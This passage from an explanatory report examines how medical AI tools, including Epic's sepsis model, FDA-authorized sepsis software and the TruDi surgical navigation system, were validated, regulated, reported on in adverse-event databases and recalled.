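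| Authorization | 1998 | 2018 (Transpara) | 2021 (GI Genius) |
| Wide use in the US | By 2008 | Used by about half of surveyed breast radiologists since 2024; share of exams unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence from outside the maker | 2007 | 2023, from Sweden | By 2023 |
| Action on that evidence | No clear date; separate Medicare billing ended in 2017 for another reason | No clear date | No clear date |

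Fenton's team published its results in April 2007, using data that ended in 2002, when few American clinics had CAD. The software spread mostly between those dates. Lehman and colleagues likewise published in 2015 on exams performed through 2009. By then, clinics in their network were using CAD on more than four in five screening mammograms, and dropping it would have meant changing an established routine.

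## The Epic sepsis model: wide use without clearance

Epic's sepsis model came into wide use in American hospitals without FDA authorization, unlike the products in the preceding sections. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many of the country's hospitals, released the model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

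### What the model predicts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and nearly 270,000 die, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but no single test can confirm sepsis, and its first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in less serious illnesses. A major international guideline strongly recommends that hospitals screen for sepsis, which is one reason so many use automated alerts.

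The first version of Epic's model used data from the patient's record, including age, laboratory results and medications. It applied a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each input and combines them into a probability. The model gave every adult in the emergency department or a hospital bed a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Staff got an alert when the score passed a threshold.

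A hospital that already kept its records in Epic's software could run the model without buying equipment or connecting another company's product, because the software held the data and had the screens for showing alerts. Stanford, by contrast, needed about a year to get IDx-DR through its security and computer checks. One decision can also cover many hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 95 health care organizations were using the second version of the model in 731 hospitals in August 2025, or nearly eight per organization.

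### The Michigan study

Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan Medical School led the best-known independent test of the model's first version, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. His team examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

The Michigan team measured the model's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. They used the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

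*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of two Houston emergency departments, summarizes the result as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at a standard alert threshold. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed most sepsis cases. Doctors may still have treated the patients it missed, since they can recognize sepsis without an alert.

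Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company also said that customers could read the model's accuracy measurements and training details on its customer website. A hospital could consult those figures, but they came from Epic, and researchers without access to the site could not check them.

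### Why Epic's figures were higher

Much of the disagreement concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition "based on billing codes alone is imprecise". Hospital staff assign billing codes for payment, usually after the patient has left. The codes show which patients the hospital recorded as having sepsis, but they do not reliably show when it started. The Michigan team instead looked for clinical signs of sepsis and when it began.

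The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model processes the order, which raises the patient's score above the alert threshold. At 6:00 the patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis. The alert came almost four hours before the patient met the criteria, but the doctor had already acted. A test that counts such alerts as successes partly measures how well the model detects doctors' suspicions.

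Wong and colleagues list both problems as possible reasons for the first version's poor results, and add that it may have worked less well at hospitals unlike those where Epic developed it. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 study similarly said that a model that succeeds in one place or period may fail in another. It called for independent testing of commercial models before widespread use, and for data scientists at each health system who could do that testing.

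### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, starting when each system put it into use. They also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so not every hospital had a figure as low as Michigan's. The second version did better at all four systems.

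To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the second version flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, for correctly flagged patients | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

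Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, close to the independent results. But one hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer.

The model seems to work best on patients who arrive with an infection. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a referral center with sicker patients and longer stays. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict because those patients often have several other illnesses. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count, and they made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

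A model with an AUC of 0.9 can also produce many false alarms. The table counts each patient once, and one score above the threshold at any time before sepsis counts as a success. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, so the model had many chances to be right. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When Wong and colleagues looked only 12 hours ahead, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but barely improved their accuracy.

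*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found an even larger difference. The second version's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospitalization once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction. It produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both AUCs are correct, but only the lower one reflects how useful an individual alert is to the person who receives it.

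Circularity is hard to remove from even a careful test of a model already in use, because the model's alerts can change the outcomes it is tested against. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes it look correct, or prompt treatment that prevents sepsis, which makes it look false. The four health systems' sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so the bias was probably small there. But all four had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the results may not apply to hospitals that use it as delivered.

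The study did not examine whether the model reduces deaths, which depends largely on what staff do after an alert. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% reduction in mortality at a New Jersey health system that used a different Epic model, which predicts general deterioration. The health system sent the alerts directly to teams that go to the bedside, and the teams may have contributed as much to the reduction as the predictions did.

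### Sepsis tools with FDA authorization

The FDA authorized its first sepsis prediction software, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route on April 2, 2024, six years after Epic's model reached hospitals. The order from FDA (2024) limits the software to patients for whom a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The software uses up to 22 inputs to place each patient in one of four risk groups. In Prenosis's study, 3% of patients in the lowest group had sepsis, compared with 70% in the highest, according to Innolitics. The AUC was 0.81.

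False alarms are easier to avoid here than in Epic's setting, because a doctor must first suspect sepsis, which excludes most patients who don't have it. This requirement also means the software can't alert staff to a patient nobody is worried about.

The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which monitors all adult patients in emergency departments and hospital wards, is a closer match to Epic's model. The company, which grew out of Johns Hopkins University research, applied for 510(k) clearance in March 2025 and received it on April 30, 2026, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. The device was tested on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, and physicians reviewed every case that might have been sepsis (FDA, 2026). The software flagged 185 of 233 septic patients within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. Its specificity was 89.5%, and 11.7% of individual flags were correct.

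Before the study, the company had set a target that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity missed the target, with a lower end of 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device, citing its overall performance.

The file allows a rough comparison with Epic's model. The software flagged 784 patients who did not have sepsis, so about 19% of flagged patients had it. That is within the 13% to 26% range that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's second version, although the Bayesian software caught a larger share of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different hospitals, so the difference in sensitivity may not hold in a direct comparison. Even the authorized software had a high rate of false alarms, which are hard to avoid when only about 3% of patients have sepsis.

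Authorization brought obligations that Epic's model never had. The 2024 order requires makers of this kind of software to test it on representative patients, disclose the results in the labeling, and keep checking its performance after sale. They must also have a procedure for telling users how well it currently performs. The Bayesian file is public and shows that the product missed its target.

Hospitals were also using the Bayesian system long before its clearance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study covering more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Clinicians may have acted more often on alerts for patients with clearer symptoms or a better chance of recovery, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.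 In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device, the same kind that the Viz.ai stroke alert received.

### Where the legal line falls

The 2016 exemption for decision support software has four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional independently check the basis of those recommendations. A product that fails any one of these conditions remains a device.

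When Epic released its model in 2018, the FDA had published only draft guidance on how it would interpret these conditions. It issued a revised draft in 2019 and the final version in September 2022, when hospitals had been using Epic's model for four years. According to MedTech Dive, the final version treated software as a device if it gives a risk score or the probability of a medical condition. Under that version, software for time-critical decisions also failed the condition about recommendations.

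The FDA defended its 2022 approach in January 2025 by rejecting a petition against it, then loosened parts of the approach in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A risk score for future heart disease can now qualify.

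The revision also removed time-critical decisions from the condition about recommendations, as Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry* explains. Urgency still counts under the condition about independent review, according to Faruq and Deoras (2026) in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, so the change doesn't necessarily exempt sepsis alerts. A doctor with minutes to act is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning behind an alert, and people under time pressure are more likely to defer to a computer. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, although the FDA may not enforce its device requirements for a longer-term score.

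Under FDA's guidance, software is a device if it analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. For sepsis alerts, it changed the reasoning more than the result. The looser rules matter more for less urgent products, including some generative AI tools.

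Under the FDA's published guidance, Epic's model appears to be a device that needs authorization. But the guidance is not legally binding, and a company can argue that its product meets the conditions in the law. Publishing the guidance also didn't remove any product from hospitals. Almost three years after the 2022 version came out, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's second model, and more than 100 organizations still used its first.

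### Who was left to check

Without an FDA review, hospitals were responsible for checking whether the model worked on their patients. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found in national survey data that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some patient groups than others.

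*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. It also distinguishes hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models from those that evaluated only some.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it for | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 |
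|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |
| Performance after installation | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The 61% and 44% in the earlier study are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models. Comparing them with the 2024 totals of 82% and 74% would therefore exaggerate the improvement. The share of hospitals doing any evaluation barely changed, but more of them evaluated most of the models they used.

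Very few hospitals said they did no evaluation, but in 2024, 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know of any testing, there may not have been much. Only 51% of hospitals responded that year. The researchers adjusted for size, location and similar characteristics, but hospitals with weak oversight may still have been less willing to answer.

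Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a larger system, and 56% of rural hospitals used it, compared with 81% of urban ones. Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were also less likely to report testing for accuracy and bias. The hospitals with the fewest staff to check a model may therefore rely most on the vendor's figures.

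A hospital's electronic health record vendor strongly influences whether it uses these models. Among customers of the market leader, presumably Epic, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. Four in five hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of their models from their record vendor.

Hospitals that report evaluating a model may have done very different amounts of work. One may have compared a month of alerts with its billing codes. Another may have reviewed patients' records, determined when each case of sepsis began, and excluded alerts that came after treatment. Both could say they had tested for accuracy, but the first method could repeat the errors behind Epic's original figures. Even two careful teams could report very different AUCs for the same model, depending on whether they counted patients or predictions.

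In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a dedicated committee or department heads. Sharing responsibility can bring in both clinical and technical knowledge, but each group may assume that another is monitoring the results. Statistical monitoring can detect some declines in performance automatically, but someone still has to decide which patients had sepsis and how to respond to a decline.

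### The four dates

| | Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Epic sepsis model, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First available | 2018, without FDA authorization | 2022, without FDA authorization |
| Wide use | By 2021 | By August 2025 |
| Evidence from outside the maker | June 2021 | 2025 in an emergency department; February 2026 across four health systems |
| Action on that evidence | Revised model in 2022; hospitals switched at different times | No clear date |

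Epic released its revised model about a year after the Michigan study, but hospitals took much longer to replace the original. All four health systems in the 2026 study used version 1 for their alerts until they installed version 2, between August 2023 and November 2024. The University of Michigan switched last, more than three years after its own researchers published their study.

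## The TruDi surgical navigation system and the FDA's adverse event reports

In 2021 the medical device company Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports of problems with TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in about four years afterward. These reports can't establish whether the AI harmed anyone, partly because nobody publishes how many operations surgeons perform with the system. The FDA has received no reports for most other AI devices, which is just as hard to interpret.

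### The injuries and the lawsuits

Surgeons use TruDi in operations on the sinuses and the base of the skull, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the system in 2018 and later added two features, TruSeg and TruPath. According to India Med Today's *Acclarent launches ENT navigation technology powered by AI*, these features use machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and to calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

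Reuters reported the case in a February 2026 investigation, which Tuoi Tre News also published as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The eight earlier reports described seven malfunctions and one injury. The later ones described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

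Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the system. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, although the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material private. The surgeon had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from it through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

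Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to any injury. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Both suits were still active in February 2026, and no outcome appears to have become public since. By July 2026 the law firm Morgan & Morgan was advertising for more clients in *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*. The firm blames a software defect and does not mention AI. It also gives October 2025 as the date of a recall that Acclarent began in September 2023.

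### Why the rise in reports is hard to interpret

Reports rose from eight in three years, about 2.7 a year, to 100 in four years, or 25 a year, a roughly ninefold increase. The chance of a report per operation did not change if surgeons also performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, but it roughly tripled if they performed only three times as many. Surgeons probably used TruDi less in the earlier period, when it was new, but the FDA's database can't be used to calculate the change in risk because it does not record how often doctors use a device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, describes the same limit.

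People may also have become more willing to report. In September 2023 Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault and asked them to report any problems to the company. Lawsuits can draw attention to a product too. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

TruDi also had location errors with other known causes. It has been recalled at least five times, each time for faults that could make the system show an instrument in the wrong position.

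| Recall began | Products affected | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 14 suction instruments | Poor calibration |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Poor calibration |
| September 2023 | 141 navigation systems, when used with certain curettes (scraping tools) | Software displayed the tip in the wrong place |
| July 2024 | 265 suction instruments | Poor calibration |
| October 2025 | 1,198 instrument adapters | Poor accuracy with certain versions of another part |

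The 2023 entry comes from the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The others come from copies of FDA data on the website RegDataLab, under the recall numbers *Z-0824-2020* (2020), *Z-0415-2022* (2021), *Z-2507-2024* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026* (2025).

The first recall came more than two years before TruDi had AI. The second began about a month after Acclarent announced the AI features, and its notice listed carotid artery damage as a possible result. Miscalibrated instruments could therefore explain some of the reports from late 2021 onward. Reuters does not say whether the surgeon used any of the recalled products on Ralph or Fernihough.

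TruDi's design also makes it less likely that the AI itself misplaced the instruments. According to Innolitics, in a version that the FDA cleared in 2023, a pad creates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. The AI features instead identify anatomy and plan a path. They could still mislead a surgeon by mislabeling a structure or drawing a path too close to an artery.

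Adding AI also meant changing the software, which can introduce faults in parts of the program that contain no AI. The FDA gave the cause of the 2023 recall as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. According to one of the lawsuits, TruDi was safer before the software changes. That could be true even if the AI worked as intended.

To determine what role the AI played, investigators would need to know which software version and instruments the surgeon used in each reported case and whether the AI features were on. They would also need the number of operations performed with each version. Integra could probably supply some of this information but has no obligation to publish it.

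### Who has to report a problem

The federal regulation 21 CFR Part 803, summarized in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), determines who must report problems with a device. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, including those resulting from user error or from poor design or labeling. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. They normally have 30 days to report, but only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

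Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the device's maker, or a serious injury to the maker. They don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors, nurses and patients can report problems on the FDA's MedWatch website, but the law does not require them to.

Suppose a navigation system shows an instrument several millimeters from its true position and the surgeon notices in time. The hospital has no duty to tell anyone. If the surgeon mentions the error to the company's representative, the company has to decide whether it could seriously injure a patient if it happened again. If so, the company has 30 days to report it to the FDA, which adds the report to MAUDE, its public database of adverse events. If the surgeon tells nobody, the company may never learn of the error.

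MAUDE classifies each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also has fields for details such as when and where the event happened, and for a free-text description. Many of these fields are empty, and Babic and colleagues found more gaps in reports on AI devices than in reports on devices generally.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
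| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter especially for AI because its performance can depend on a hospital's patients and equipment. If ten reports about a program all came from clinics with the same scanner, nobody could find that pattern from these fields.

The classification can also be misleading. Both deaths in the data Babic and colleagues studied involved people who used a DarioHealth blood glucose meter. In one case the caller said the death had nothing to do with the meter, and in the other nothing indicated a connection. MAUDE still lists both as deaths, so a researcher who counted deaths without reading the descriptions would attribute them to an AI device.

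### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

A navigation error is one of the easier faults to report because the surgeon can often see that the position on the screen is wrong, and any injury happens during the operation. Fernihough's suit alleges that an Acclarent representative was in the room when her artery burst. When diagnostic software misses a tumor or a blood clot, much more has to happen before the FDA learns of it.

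First, someone has to discover the miss, perhaps months later and at a different hospital, and then find out that software analyzed the original scan and failed to flag it. As with older detection software for mammograms, the miss will usually look like the radiologist's mistake. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons why hospital staff do not report problems with any medical device, whether or not it uses AI. They may not connect the event with the device or know how to report it, and many work in places where reporting is uncommon.

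Even someone who knows that the software missed a tumor may not think of it as a malfunction. A program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one case in ten when it works as its maker described. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy. But if the program gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. Someone would have to compare the predictions with the diagnoses for the whole group to discover this, because no single patient's report would reveal it.

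Some failures never produce an event to report. If an alert is wrong so often that doctors ignore it, they have no reason to call it a malfunction, and no one would trace a patient's injury to it.

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a post by the British consultancy Hardian Health, argues that makers should have to report every cancer their software misses, because a miss could seriously harm the patient. The regulation gives this view some support, since it covers injuries that a device may have contributed to as well as malfunctions. But the maker of a widely used product would then file thousands of reports about software that performed as labeled. The FDA could learn little from those reports without knowing how many scans the software had analyzed. A regular count of scans, alerts and confirmed misses would be more informative than separate reports.

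### What the reports describe

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. The reports were clearly concentrated in a few products. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patient samples and DarioHealth's glucose meter together accounted for 63% of them. Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure appears too high, because the four largest product types in their own breakdown account for only 82% of the reports, and four devices can't account for more than that.

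Most of these reports have little to do with the problems people usually expect from AI. Many reports about the bioMérieux machine describe misidentified microbes, apparently because its reference library was limited. Some reports about the glucose meter involve user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions rather than injuries, compared with 77% for devices without AI.

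A separate review, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024), examined 429 reports to see whether AI might have contributed to the problem. It classed 108 (25%) as possibly related to AI and another 148 (35%) as having too little information to tell. The remaining 40% or so concerned something else, such as a broken part. This is another reason not to treat the 100 reports on TruDi as 100 failures of AI.

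Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some described possible AI errors. A June 2025 report said that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. The report described no harm, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said it did not indicate a safety problem. At least 16 other reports said that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that the device had missed only one event, and attributed some of the others to how data were displayed.

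The totals differ widely between studies because researchers used different device lists and matched reports to devices in different ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports for 691 devices, about half as many as Babic's team found for a somewhat larger set. Lin and colleagues searched by authorization number, which may miss reports that give only a product name. But few devices had any reports in these studies. Lin and colleagues found reports for 36 devices (5.2%), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found them for 52 devices (5.8%) in a newer set of 903.

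None of these studies can estimate how often AI devices harm patients. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier analysis in which 16% of 266 reports described actual harm, but this is a share of reports rather than of patients. The review found no estimate in the literature of harm relative to how often the devices were used.

### HeartFlow's reports about itself

HeartFlow, whose heart test has more insurance claims than any other AI service, also has one of the highest counts of adverse event reports. Hardian Health found 137 reports and no recalls for HeartFlow's type of product. HeartFlow filed a large share of these reports itself. It regularly reviews its own results and tells the FDA about possible errors, including disease it may have missed.

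Babic and colleagues describe one such case, in which a patient's HeartFlow analysis in January 2019 came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had another CT scan, and it emerged that the first result was wrong. Doctors urgently sent the patient for a procedure to examine the heart's arteries. HeartFlow reported the case as an injury, then investigated and found that one of its analysts had made a mistake.

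Babic and colleagues consider this a misclassification because the software did not cause the error. That view seems too narrow, because HeartFlow's technicians are part of the service a hospital buys, and the patient received a wrong result from that service. If companies reported only errors they could trace to an algorithm, the FDA would not learn how the whole product performs. But the example shows why anyone reporting a problem with an AI device should state whether the algorithm, a technician or the clinician made the mistake.

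HeartFlow is better able to find such errors than most AI companies because it analyzes every scan itself. The Swedish maker of RayStation, software for planning radiation treatment, has also reported more than 90 minor problems itself, according to Hardian Health. Ranking AI products by number of reports would place these two companies' products among the worst, although the reports partly reflect how carefully the companies look for problems. It would also give other companies a reason to look less carefully.

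### No reports for 244 products

At the other extreme, Hardian Health found ten categories of stand-alone AI software without a single adverse event report or recall. In early 2026 they contained 244 authorized devices, including:

| Type of software | Devices |
|---|---|
| Triage and notification | 83 |
| Planning of radiation treatment | 44 |
| Moving urgent scans up the reading list | 39 |
| Detection or diagnosis of possible cancers | 32 |
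| Detection of growths during endoscopy | 18 |

The count may be slightly off, since Babic and colleagues list two reports in the triage category. But two reports for 83 devices would be almost as surprising as none.

Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It rejects the first because American radiologists have adopted AI quickly, but that doesn't rule it out for many individual products. In the Dutch survey described earlier, the average radiology AI product had only two installations, and many of the 244 may have few users or none. A program that analyzes 500 scans a year may well go several years without an error that anyone notices.

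Low use can't explain the lack of reports about the most popular products, however. The triage category includes stroke alerts like Viz.ai's, and Medicare recorded 98,000 uses of one of them in fiscal year 2022. If only one in ten of those patients had a blocked artery, software with the 87.8% sensitivity from Viz.ai's test would have missed about 1,200 blockages that year. A radiologist still read each scan, so most of those patients probably got treatment, some later than they could have. But it is hard to believe that no delay ever contributed to a serious injury.

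The same calculation makes perfect safety implausible, which leaves the third explanation. Hardian Health blames makers for not taking their duty seriously and users for not filing reports. Some may be at fault, but the reporting rules probably contribute as much. A radiologist who catches a miss while reading the scan has no injury to report, and a company that hears about the miss can reasonably decide that the software performed within its stated accuracy. Both can follow the rules without the FDA receiving a report. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that these products are safe, and it isn't evidence that they are dangerous.

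### What a recall involves

A recalled product usually stays on the market. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng et al., 2025) explains that a recall can be either the removal or the correction of a product that breaks FDA rules. The FDA can order a recall, but manufacturers start nearly all of them. In the TruDi recall of September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals not to use the affected curettes with the system until they had a new software version. It asked them not to send the curettes back.

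The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I is for products with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious health problems. Class II is for products that may cause temporary or reversible problems, or that have a slight chance of causing serious ones. Class III is for products unlikely to cause any harm. All five TruDi recalls were class II, including the one whose notice mentioned damage to the carotid artery.

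Many recalls of AI devices have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' examples include a probe handle that could crack, a battery that ran low, and grease that left marks on head scans. Others involved software but not necessarily AI, such as a program that could open the wrong patient's images during a comparison. Chen and colleagues found that device or software design problems caused half of AI device recalls. The maker usually determines the cause and the FDA checks its reasoning, so these categories partly reflect how companies describe their own mistakes.

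### How often makers recall AI devices

Three studies have counted recalls of the AI devices on the FDA's list.

| | Devices studied | Devices recalled | Number of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |

The best-known figure comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), who found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) took place within a year of clearance. This is a share of recalls, not of devices, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in that time. A few devices had many recalls; one in Lin's study had 27.

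Ren and colleagues counted devices rather than recalls and found a median of 458 days between authorization and recall. More than half of the 43 recalled devices were therefore recalled more than a year after authorization, so fewer than 2.5% of all the devices they studied had a recall in the first year. In Lee's data, the share was 3.4%. These results are closer than "43% within a year" and "a median of 458 days" make them seem. The remaining difference probably comes from the dates of the two searches and how the researchers matched recalls to devices. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm Lee's numbers.

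The studies' findings on AI device recalls can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues looked at how early recalls happen, and say that the 43% is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Lin and colleagues looked at how many devices are recalled, and say that the rate is lower for AI devices than for other 510(k) devices. Reuters blurred this difference when it described Lee's result as about twice the recall rate of all devices under similar rules.

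Neither comparison is very informative. The study Lee's team used for comparison covered devices the FDA authorized between 2008 and 2017, while most AI devices are much newer. If a device has been on sale for only 18 months, any recall must have come within that time. A group with many new devices will therefore show a high share of early recalls even if its products are no worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had little follow-up time for devices cleared after 2022.

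Lin's comparison has a different problem, which is that most AI devices are stand-alone programs, while 510(k) devices in general include implants and surgical tools, which can break or arrive contaminated. In the data of Ren and colleagues, makers recalled 2.1% of stand-alone AI software but 12.1% of the AI products that combined software with equipment. A fair comparison would match AI programs with other programs, and AI scanners with other scanners, of the same age, and allow for software fixes that companies release as ordinary updates, which Lee's team did not count. Until someone does this, it isn't possible to say whether AI makes a recall more or less likely.

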